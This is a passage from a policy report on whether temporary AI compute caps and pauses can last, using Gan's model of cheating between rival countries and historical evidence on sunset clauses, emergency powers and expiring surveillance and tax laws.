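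Spreading training over many sites makes a compute cap harder to enforce. A run above the cap is illegal however many sites it uses, but inspectors find large runs by watching large clusters of chips. If developers learn to train well across many small clusters, the authorities must either watch smaller sites or accept that they may miss violations.

### Gan's model of a pause between rivals

An agreement between countries can also weaken because the number of chips keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for a complete pause on capability research by a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both continue safety research, and their compute doubles every six months.

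The follower may secretly resume capability research. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen position. This is longer than its six-month lag because much of its progress normally comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. A secret programme started a year into the pause, when the follower has four times the compute, would catch up in 8.6 months, and one started after two years would take 5.7 months. The visible gap would be the same after two years, but the leader would have less than half the original time to discover the cheating and respond.

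To deter cheating, monitoring must be likely enough to catch it within that time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if it gets caught and the two end up in an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 percent. If inspectors have 12 months, a system that takes 31 months on average to uncover a secret programme is enough. If they have 5.7 months, the average must fall to 15 months, which requires about twice as much monitoring.

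Each country will pay for monitoring only as long as the agreement still leaves it better off than a race, so it will spend at most 2.5 minus 1.0, or 1.5. At the monitoring cost Gan chose, 1.5 buys enough inspection to reach the 32 percent chance in 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth to either side.

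| Assumptions | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No agreement, even at the start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Equal rivals, with a 12-month lead decisive | 12.4 |

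Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer, and therefore more valuable to both sides. Unlike the other figures, 31.8 months marks the point from which a cheating follower can no longer catch up before Gan's pause ends on schedule in month 36 and the leader restarts. The nearby end date protects the agreement because cheating takes time to pay off, whereas a known end date caused cooperation to unravel in the repeated game described earlier.

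Most of the inputs are assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute, and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and strategic control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that the follower gains something important just by overtaking the frozen leader. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The follower's cheating would not be decisive if only finishing first mattered.

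The result also depends on how dangerous a race would be. In the main example, a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan instead uses the 80 percent chance that the simulated race produces, the leader at first prefers to stay paused even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. The agreement can then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. These particular months depend on numbers that nobody has measured, so the model's lasting lesson is that growing compute shortens the time to respond.

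### The compute waiting at the end

Compute that doubles every six months is 16 times larger after two years and about 1,000 times larger after five. A cap on training does not stop this growth, and all the accumulated compute becomes available for training when the cap expires. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, a developer with 16 times the compute can do what would have taken 144 times the compute two years earlier. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so after a two-year pause research restarts at four times its old speed, and some of the time gained during the pause is lost.

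This is the main objection to Plan A, the best-known proposal for a long pause. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A through a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each side could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips were in sites open to its auditors.

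Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the accumulating chips to flammable material. In the Plan A scenario, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the agreement holds back software. Forethought accepts that the extra compute could help make AI safer, but warns that if the agreement broke down, AI progress would be far faster than if there had never been a pause. The later increase is about one doubling a year, half the rate in Gan's main example, so under Gan's model Plan A's pause would lose its effect more slowly, but it also has to last 60 months.

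Whether the stockpile cancels the benefit of a pause depends on what people learn in the meantime. In Gan's simulations, a two-year pause with safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent, even though development restarts with far more compute. This assumes that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's programme. If the other country finishes its programme regardless, the chance falls only to 79 percent. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* similarly argues that a pause that fails to reduce the danger can leave the world worse off, with more compute stockpiled and less political will for another attempt, but that even a naive slowdown is probably better than none.

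### Keeping a cap effective

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve, as the draft treaty allows. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the cap regularly, using broad capability tests and lowering it whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. Lawmakers could also write a schedule of reductions into the law. In the earlier bargaining example, the lenient lawmaker could block any tightening of a permanent cap. With a schedule, the lower cap takes effect unless the lenient lawmaker wins a vote to stop it.

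A schedule works only if it lowers the cap as fast as methods improve. If the law lowers the cap threefold a year but methods improve tenfold, the gap still closes by a factor of 3.3 a year, and a cap with R = 100 fails after 3.8 years instead of two. A schedule that is too fast bans harmless training. Because the estimates vary, legislators would struggle to choose the right rate in advance, which favours a panel that can respond to tests.

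Lower caps are also harder to enforce. The draft treaty lets people keep up to sixteen H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. If that allowance had to shrink by a factor of three each year, it would reach a single chip in two and a half years. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with 10,000 such chips by its cooling equipment, but a site with 100 fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. Under the erosion formula, a cap would have to fall 100-fold over 4.2 years at the slowest rate in Barnett's range.

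Governments could instead restrict the research that makes the cap obsolete. *The Closing Window* argues that restraint will not last more than a few months without some restriction of this kind. MIRI's draft treaty would ban research that advances general AI capabilities, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It thinks verification is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Verification would work much less well once AI systems can do the research, and states with secret military programmes may refuse to let inspectors in.

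Limits on chip production slow or stop the growth of the chip stockpile. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows, so it would stop shrinking if production stopped. Production limits are more practical than they sound because one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and another, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Both MIRI's treaty and Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal include production caps. However, these caps leave customers with fewer AI services, even from models that everyone considers safe, and governments that expect a cap may stockpile chips before it begins. A moratorium on data centres is weaker than a production cap because chips can pile up in warehouses while it lasts.

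### What a later government could not undo

The order in which governments adopt these measures matters because some losses are harder to reverse than others. *The Closing Window* grades, by reversibility, fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Four are reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspection. Six are difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places nobody tracks and advances in training across many sites. Five are almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new and more efficient approaches to AI, and the development or release of catastrophically dangerous models, including models that can operate on their own.

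These grades are one researcher's judgment, but the reasoning behind the last group is hard to dispute. Governments can inspect chips and switch them off, but nobody can make researchers forget a published method or prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. A government that lets a cap lapse can vote to restore it two years later, but if methods have improved tenfold a year in the meantime, the cap would have to be a hundred times lower to hold back the same systems.

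## Statistical and experimental studies of sunset clauses

No legal cap on AI compute has yet reached its end date, but legislatures have long put end dates on other laws. The U.S. Congress wrote one into the Sedition Act of 1798, which lapsed at the end of John Adams's presidency. Since the 1970s, most American states have adopted general sunset laws. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) explains that these laws make the legislature review agencies or programmes regularly and vote to keep them.

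An end date can help a law pass, lead someone to review it, and end it. Any of these can happen without the others. A legislature might accept a harsh measure because it is temporary, then renew it every few years without examining it.

### Whether an end date helps a law pass

*Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) uses a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 110th U.S. Congress (2007–2009). About 31 percent of the bills had some kind of time limit. Of those, 13 percent became law, compared with 5 percent of the others. But this gap could be misleading, because sponsors may add end dates to bills that are in trouble.

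To deal with this, Fagan and Bilgel needed something that affects whether a legislator uses an end date but doesn't otherwise influence the bill's chances. They chose the legislator's number of children. On that basis, *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* estimates the average effect of a sunset clause at 60 percent, or about 20 percent for bills that already have one. The choice is questionable because legislators with more children may also be older or more senior, which could affect a bill's chances in other ways. The thesis *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, which also analyses 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress, reports only "qualified support" for the theory that temporary laws are easier to pass.

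A count of bills also can't show whose minds the end date changed. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) tested this with 1,639 American adults recruited online in 2019. Each participant read about one proposed law, meant either to reduce drug overdose deaths or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans. The proposal was liberal (such as legalising supervised injection sites), conservative (such as tougher penalties for drug possession) or neutral. It either had no end date, expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, or expired after five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked.

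Neither kind of sunset clause raised support overall. Both raised support for the conservative laws, and much of the increase came from liberals. Conservatives did not become more willing to support liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromises.

The difference between liberals and conservatives is the study's least reliable finding. The sample was too small to compare people reliably within political groups, and Underhill and Ayres did not correct for running multiple statistical tests. The participants were also not legislators. There is little reason to expect the same pattern for a cap on AI, which may not divide people along the same lines as drug policy. The lack of any overall effect is more useful here because it suggests an end date alone may not win much public support.

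Three Israeli experiments suggest that an end date raises support for a measure more when people can compare it with the alternatives. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked Jewish Israelis whether the security service should be allowed to use physical means when interrogating terrorism suspects. When people saw only one version, the end date did not reliably change approval. In one experiment, 53.3 percent approved the measure for six months, and 52.6 percent approved it when the question mentioned no time limit.

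In another experiment, 395 people could reject the measure, approve it permanently or choose one of three temporary periods. Of these, 43.8 percent chose a temporary period, 17.5 percent chose permanent approval and 38.7 percent rejected the measure. Compared with the earlier results, the temporary options seem to have drawn more people away from permanent approval than from rejection, though the comparison is rough because the samples were different. In both of the other experiments, however, about 11 percent of those who had refused the measure accepted it when offered a temporary or shorter version.

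People also tended to choose whichever temporary period was shortest. When the list began at six months, 12.6 percent chose one year, compared with 32.5 percent when it began at one year. Public support for a six-month AI pause in a poll might therefore reflect the options offered more than how long people think the work will take.

*The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) argues that legislators should not make a law temporary merely to overcome opposition. If an end date is only a way of getting votes, there may be no plan for what information to collect before the deadline.

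### Whether an end date produces a review

Texas has an unusually thorough review process. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), state law sets a date on which an agency will close unless the Legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. The agency first evaluates itself. The commission's staff then investigate whether Texas still needs the agency and how well it works, and publish a report. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on recommendations to the Legislature, which makes the final decision.

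These reviews often lead to changes. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that 80 percent of its recommendations since 2001 have become law. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, the process eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit, held by more than 100,000 people and businesses in fields such as guard dog training. The commission has an interest in making its work look good, but anyone can check whether those licences still exist.

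Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, explain why legislators might value such reviews even if they close few agencies. An agency answers to the governor from day to day, so its policies tend to drift toward the governor's preferences. Lawmakers can threaten its budget, but the agency is often part of a large department, and few people would believe a threat to defund all of it. An end date is a more believable threat because the agency will close unless lawmakers act. Texas once let its dental licensing board expire after the board failed to reach a compromise that lawmakers wanted.

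Baugus and Bose had expected legislators to use reviews mainly to attract donations and other favours, the rent extraction described earlier. They looked at the committees in 25 states and found that five were more partisan than the legislature as a whole, four involved legislative leaders, and only one met both conditions. They concluded that there were fewer opportunities for rent extraction than they had expected. This evidence is indirect, because they did not measure whether donations rose before the deadlines. Their case for bargaining is also mostly theoretical, supported by legislators' comments and a few examples.

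The link between end dates and careful review looks weaker in Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Using several methods, Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov found that temporary laws grew from 3.49 percent of legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth (*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, 2017). He also found a large gap between how the Knesset used temporary laws and how scholars often recommend using them, as a way to experiment and learn. This is only one parliament, but the findings suggest that more end dates do not necessarily mean more learning.

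Reviews are also costly. Underhill and Ayres cite a 1990 survey by Richard Kearney, who found that twelve American states had stopped their sunset reviews. The reasons included the expense, heavy lobbying, low public participation and disappointment that so few agencies closed. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group that wants smaller government, complains that the pressure to pass sunset bills lets interest groups use the process to enlarge agencies. A bill to renew an AI cap could attract unrelated demands in the same way.

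The boldest claim for state sunset laws comes from a 2025 article by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, which compares the economies of states that adopted such laws with those of states that did not, from the early 1960s to the early 2020s. In a summary published with the data for *An Iridescent Sunset*, Quandt and Jones (2026) estimate that sunset laws raised output per person by 59.8 percent, or $14,000. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt gives a figure of about 27 percent, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption. He adds that the average is meaningfully smaller when the analysis excludes states without a good match, and that the estimated effects are negative for some groups of states.

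Even the 27 percent estimate is hard to believe. Over ten years, it would mean about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, enough to more than double the usual growth in American output per person. States that adopted sunset laws may have grown faster for other reasons. Baugus and Bose cite a dissertation by Jonathan Waller that found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws, so it is unclear how the laws could have produced such a large gain.

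Jones and Quandt also compared individual states with a weighted combination of similar states. Only Tennessee showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, each Tennessee agency rule expires within a year unless the legislature explicitly renews it. Quandt, the institute's chief economist, concludes that sunset laws work when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal requires an active choice. This is plausible and fits Baugus and Bose's bargaining argument, but the strongest evidence for it comes from a single state.

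According to Quandt, the gains taper off about five years after adoption. The first reviews eliminate the least useful agencies, and the survivors then learn how to pass them. If so, the first review of an AI limit may be more thorough than later ones, when both the regulator and the companies know what reviewers will ask.

### How often laws and agencies end

Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 reviews in eleven states between 2005 and 2014. The table combines these results with the Texas commission's own totals since 1977.

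| Reviews | Number | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven states | 505 | 104 | 21% |
| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 25 | 11% |
| The same states without Ohio and Texas | 152 | 11 | 7% |
| Texas since 1977, abolished outright | 603 | 42 | 7% |
| Texas since 1977, including agencies whose work moved elsewhere | 603 | 96 | 16% |

Ohio makes a large difference because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees, which are easier to close. In four of the eleven states, no agency or law ended. But renewal often came with changes. In a small, unscientific sample of fifteen reviews, Baugus and Bose found seven renewals with significant changes or recommendations, five without, two abolitions and one postponed decision.

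The 7 percent rate for Texas probably understates how often a real threat of closure leads to abolition, because some reviews concern bodies that the Legislature cannot close through the sunset process. Nine of the twelve bodies under review in the 2025 session were of this kind, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025). Of the other three, the Legislature continued the prison department and the information technology department, and abolished the Lottery Commission.

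The lottery itself survived under stricter rules. After a critical review and a series of missteps by the agency, lawmakers closed it by letting its renewal bill fail and moved its work to the state licensing department. They also banned companies that buy lottery tickets on customers' behalf and limited how many tickets anyone can buy in one transaction. Counting this case simply as a termination would leave out the transfer and the new restrictions.

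The renewal bill for the Texas Ethics Commission failed in the same session. But that agency had no automatic closing date, so it continued, with its next review due in 12 years. The Legislature can also change an agency's closing date before it arrives. A 2025 Texas act moves the veterinary board's closing date from 2027 to 2033 if related legislation passes.

Bar-Siman-Tov found a different pattern in Israel, where most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, contrary to the common belief that such laws rarely end. One likely reason for the difference is that a temporary law may deal with a passing problem, whereas a state agency has staff and a continuing job. Even when a temporary law expires, its policy may continue, because a parliament can replace it with a permanent law.

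None of these figures measures the effect of the end date itself. If a legislature would have abolished 5 percent of its agencies without the reviews, a 7 percent abolition rate would mean they added little.

The Israeli experiments provide a more controlled comparison, though only of opinions. In the first experiment, with 1,206 people, 59.2 percent approved of the interrogation policy when it was described as new, and 74.8 percent when it was described as already in place. Whether the policy had existed for six months or five years made no significant difference. Motsenok and colleagues attribute the increase to a preference for existing arrangements. They acknowledge that some respondents may also have assumed that the policy had worked, although the survey gave no information about its results.

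### Expiring U.S. tax provisions

Kysar argues that US legislative budget rules give Congress another reason to set end dates, because temporary tax cuts appear to cost less than permanent ones. The end dates in the 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, for instance, reduced its projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Many of the cuts, including lower income tax rates, were due to expire at the end of 2025, but critics predicted that Congress would probably extend them.

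In July 2025, Congress made many of them permanent. The House approved the law by 218 votes to 214 and the Senate by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Tax provisions in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The law kept the lower individual rates, which the Joint Committee on Taxation (2025) estimated would alone cost about $2.2 trillion over the decade. Brownstein's *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) lists several business provisions that also became permanent, including a deduction for owners of certain businesses and faster write-offs for investment and research.

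The end dates did force Congress to decide. Muresianu and Cluggish, writing for the Tax Foundation, call the coming expiry a central reason the 2025 law passed. They add that the final version made many provisions permanent that the House had wanted to keep temporary, but left other temporary provisions for a future Congress. This supports Gersen's point that an end date can force a subject onto the agenda. But Congress could meet the deadline without examining whether each provision had worked.

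Other tax provisions lapsed. Congress enlarged its health insurance subsidies during the pandemic and later extended the increase through 2025. According to Deloitte (2026), a further extension was a main point of dispute in the 2025 government shutdown, but the agreement to reopen the government left it out, and the increase expired on December 31. A tax credit for employers who hire from certain groups expired the same day, as did special write-offs for motorsports venues and film production. Miller & Chevalier's *TAX TAKE* reports that members of both parties wanted to restore the hiring credit. Gersen's example of a renewal that ignored the evidence was a similar hiring credit.

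Politics probably explains the two largest outcomes better than evidence does. A Republican Congress passed the 2017 tax cuts, and another Republican Congress made many of them permanent. Democrats enlarged the health insurance subsidies, which lapsed after the party lost control of Congress and the presidency. The end dates mattered because they determined which Congress would decide. A temporary AI limit would face the same risk of lapsing if its end date fell after a change of government.

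### Applying the record to AI limits

Review cycles of four to twelve years, typical for American states, would be far too slow for a fixed compute cap like the earlier one with R = 100, which lasted two years when methods improved tenfold a year. The current Texas review round began in September 2025 and ends with the legislative session in June 2027. If that cap began at the start of such a round, then after 21 months the capability would need less than twice the compute the cap allowed. Tennessee's one-year limit on new rules is closer to the speed a cap would require.

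The renewal rates for agencies are also a poor guide to whether the cap itself would survive. Members of a licensed profession may want to keep the board that regulates them because it can limit competition, but companies restrained by a compute cap may want it to lapse. The rates are a better guide to whether the office that administers the cap would survive, because that office is more like a Texas agency.

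The experiments suggest that public support for a cap could grow once the cap is in force, but they do not establish this. Most respondents probably did not expect to be interrogated as terrorism suspects, so they could approve of that policy without being affected by it. An AI limit, however, might deny people a service they already use. It might also lose support if a foreign company released a better model while the limit was in force.

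Lawmakers could require evidence as a condition of renewal. Underhill and Ayres distinguish between laws that lapse after a poor evaluation and need a vote to continue after a good one, and laws that continue automatically after a good one. For an AI cap, the evaluation would have to test whether the danger remains, because a cap that prevented a disaster might otherwise look unnecessary. If the cap continued automatically after a finding that the danger remains, a deadlocked legislature would not end it by accident. But the companies and the government would have a strong reason to influence whoever made the finding.

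In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes regular reviews of the actual costs and benefits of major federal regulations, beginning with a pilot study. Such a review would be harder for a cap on AI because, although customers can report which services they lost, nobody can directly count the disasters that the cap prevented. The reviewers would need tests of what systems near the cap can do and how well developers can control them.

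Motsenok and colleagues suggest requiring a larger majority to extend a temporary measure, so that legislators do not renew it out of habit. This would help keep temporary measures from becoming permanent, but it would also make it easier to end a limit that is still needed. If renewing an AI cap required two-thirds of the votes, just over a third of the legislature could block renewal, and developers might train a dangerous model before the others could restore the cap.

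## The record of emergency powers

Governments usually adopt emergency powers in a hurry and call them temporary, and they would probably do the same with a cap on AI after a serious accident. Many of these powers are old enough that we can see what happened after the emergency passed.

### National emergencies in the United States

In the early 1970s, a Senate committee searched federal law and found more than 470 emergency powers that Congress had granted to presidents, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025). Congressional investigators also found that the country had been in a state of emergency for over 40 years. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which makes the president reconsider each emergency every year (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2024).

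Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, declaring an emergency lets the president use special powers in other laws. The act does not define an emergency. Most declarations rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president freeze foreigners' property and restrict trade with them. Each declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it by publishing a short notice and sending it to Congress.

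The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. The table groups them by the status and dates in that list.

| Status in June 2026 | Declarations | Median length |
|---|---|---|
| Declared or renewed within the past year | 47 | 11.2 years so far |
| Ended | 34 | 4.4 years |
| No ending or recent renewal on record | 10 | Unclear |

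The median of 4.4 years understates how long emergencies last, because it leaves out the most durable ones, which are still in effect. Of the 54 emergencies that presidents declared at least ten years ago and whose fate is on record, 34 lasted ten years or more.

Some of the short emergencies ended only because another declaration replaced them. One declared in June 1994 to keep export controls in force lasted seven weeks before a new one replaced it. Congress had put an end date on the Export Administration Act, the law behind those controls, and when it lapsed, presidents used emergency powers to keep enforcing its regulations. The latest emergency of this kind dates from August 2001 and is still in force, although Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018. The government also used export controls against two AI models in 2026.

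President Carter declared the oldest emergency still in force on 14 November 1979, in response to Iran's seizure of American embassy staff. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president from Reagan onward has renewed the emergency every year (Little, 2025). The latest renewal, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), extends it to November 2027 on the grounds that relations with Iran are not yet normal and the two countries are still carrying out the agreements of January 1981.

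The first reason would apply to many unfriendly governments, and the second concerns the aftermath of the hostage crisis. Neither describes an emergency in the ordinary sense. The president does not have to present evidence to anyone who could refuse the renewal, so this is a ratchet rather than a reviewed renewal. It is also unclear what ending the emergency would change in practice, because a separate emergency from 1995 supports many other sanctions on Iran.

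An emergency can also remain in force after most of its provisions have ended. In 2014, President Obama ended the main provisions of an emergency over Iraq but left the emergency in place, and President Trump renewed it in May 2026.

### Why Congress rarely ends an emergency

The 1976 act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority of both chambers, without the president's agreement. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way. Congress must now pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). A president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 senators, even if everyone else in Congress wants it to end.

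In 2019, majorities in both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress could not override him. The act requires Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should continue, but, as The Preamble notes, Congress has almost never done so. Until 2023, according to Casey and colleagues, Congress had never tried to end an emergency involving the 1977 economic powers.

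Courts offer only a partial check on emergency powers. Diamond explains that judges often decline to decide whether an emergency exists because they treat that as a political question. They are more willing to decide whether a particular action exceeds the law the president invoked. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs because they exceeded the law he had invoked. The president still renewed the trade emergency behind many of them the following month.

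By law, then, American emergencies end by default, but this does little to limit them because the president can renew them alone. A bill called the ARTICLE ONE Act would end each emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it.

### American surveillance laws

Surveillance laws with sunset clauses are a stronger test because legislators must vote to keep them. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's powers to investigate terrorism. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006.

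The other two provisions kept their end dates. One let investigators obtain business records, and the other let a single wiretap order follow a suspect who changed phones. Congress repeatedly renewed both, along with a related 2004 power to monitor suspected terrorists with no known link to a foreign group.

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency had used the business-records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. All three powers lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress then restored them until December 2019 but ended the bulk collection.

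This comes close to a reviewed renewal, since an outside body examined the evidence and Congress changed the law. But the end dates alone did not bring this about. Congress had renewed the business-records power several times while most of the public did not know how the NSA was using it, and the review became effective only after a leak.

The three powers lapsed again in March 2020, when only the House had passed a bill to renew them. The Senate passed a different version in May, but Trump then threatened a veto and the renewal never became law. Investigators could still use the powers in cases that had begun before the lapse.

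A larger power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lapsed in 2026. It let the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years.

House leaders failed to pass either a five-year or an 18-month renewal as the April 2026 deadline approached, so Congress extended the surveillance powers only to 30 April, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). The House then passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026). Both chambers instead agreed to another 45 days, which the House approved by 261 votes to 111.

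The short extensions were partly a bargaining tool. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants tighter limits on surveillance, supported the first because it gave House critics more leverage. In the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension* (2026), he predicted that a stopgap would improve the chances of reform and expiry would reduce them.

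In June, another House vote failed and Section 702 expired for the first time, as DiMolfetta (2026) had expected in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) attributes the loss of Democratic support to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. If Sledge is right, distrust of the people who would use the power mattered more than any new finding about how well it worked.

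Surveillance continued after the lapse because existing court orders let the NSA keep collecting communications until 17 March 2027. This also weakened the pressure on lawmakers to decide. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found them in no hurry. By November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived. Despite his earlier prediction, Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

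An end date forces a decision only if somebody will notice when the law lapses. If a compute cap expired but existing permits and restrictions stayed in force for another nine months, the lapse could go unnoticed, and lawmakers would have little reason to settle the cap's future by the official deadline.

### Britain's temporary terrorism law

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It allowed police to hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge, and the home secretary to bar people from Great Britain even if they lived there. The act would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it.

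The UK Parliament kept renewing the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 and passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. Members voted regularly on whether to continue the powers, but they could not amend a renewal order, so a member who disliked one power had to accept it or vote against the whole set and risk being blamed for the next bombing.

The Terrorism Act 2000 replaced the temporary law with one that has no end date. By then, the conflict behind the 1974 act had largely subsided, after the main parties in Northern Ireland reached a peace agreement in 1998. This is a less clear example of a ratchet than it seems, because the government had another reason to keep the powers. In 1996, an inquiry by the judge Lord Lloyd had recommended permanent legislation even if peace lasted in Northern Ireland, partly because of international terrorism.

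Both explanations can be true. Officials who had used the powers for a quarter of a century were in a good position to argue that a new threat required them. However, the power to bar people from Great Britain lapsed in 1998, and the permanent law did not restore it.

### Pandemic measures that ended

By contrast, most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 ended within their two-year limit. The House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. Ministers gave up some early, including the power to detain people who might be infectious, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. A few lasted another six months, and Parliament made some arrangements for remote court hearings permanent.

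The government kept its power to order a lockdown after the act expired. Most of the lockdown rules in England came from regulations under a public health act of 1984, which remains in force. Ministers withdrew those regulations, but a later government could issue new ones. Someone who looked only at the 2020 act would therefore overestimate how much power the government had lost.

In the United States, Congress ended the national emergency over COVID-19 in April 2023, about three years after President Trump declared it. President Biden signed the resolution, but he had already planned to end the emergency a month later, so the case does not show that Congress can take emergency powers away from a president who wants to keep them.

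Other disaster and disease emergencies were also short. The one after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 lasted eight weeks, and no president renewed the 2009 emergency over swine flu. People can see when floodwater has gone down or hospitals have emptied. Pandemic rules also affected nearly everyone, including the politicians who voted on them, whereas sanctions largely affect foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections.

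These two explanations lead to different predictions for an AI limit. Customers and companies would notice a strict cap, which should create pressure to end it. But people can't see that the danger from advanced AI has passed the way they can see that a hospital ward is empty, so supporters and opponents could disagree for years about whether the cap had achieved its purpose.

### Comparisons across countries

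Nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt in *Emergencies* (2022). They compared many countries' provisions with what happened after natural disasters. More people died in disasters of similar severity when the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. Basic human rights also suffered more in countries where governments could declare an emergency more easily.

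Bjørnskov and Voigt did not expect the first result. They consider several explanations and find it most plausible that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But countries do not choose their constitutions at random. A country with a history of weak government or political violence might write strong emergency powers into its constitution and also handle disasters badly.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline during a state of emergency than without one. This is a relative increase, so if 4 percent of democracies declined in a year without an emergency, 7 percent would decline in a year with one. The crisis that led to the emergency may also have caused some of the decline.

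These studies help explain why people distrust emergency powers. But they examine deaths, rights and the health of democracy, not whether particular measures ended on time, so they provide little evidence about how long a temporary restriction on companies would last.

### Testing the ratchet

The histories of individual laws give Higgs's ratchet thesis considerable support. In 1917, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act to control trade with wartime enemies. Casey and colleagues describe how Congress extended it to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s, and how later presidents used it for Cold War sanctions and a tariff on all imports. Congress meant the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act to narrow these powers, but presidents came to use it routinely too. The fourteen PATRIOT Act provisions that became permanent and Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 also fit the thesis.

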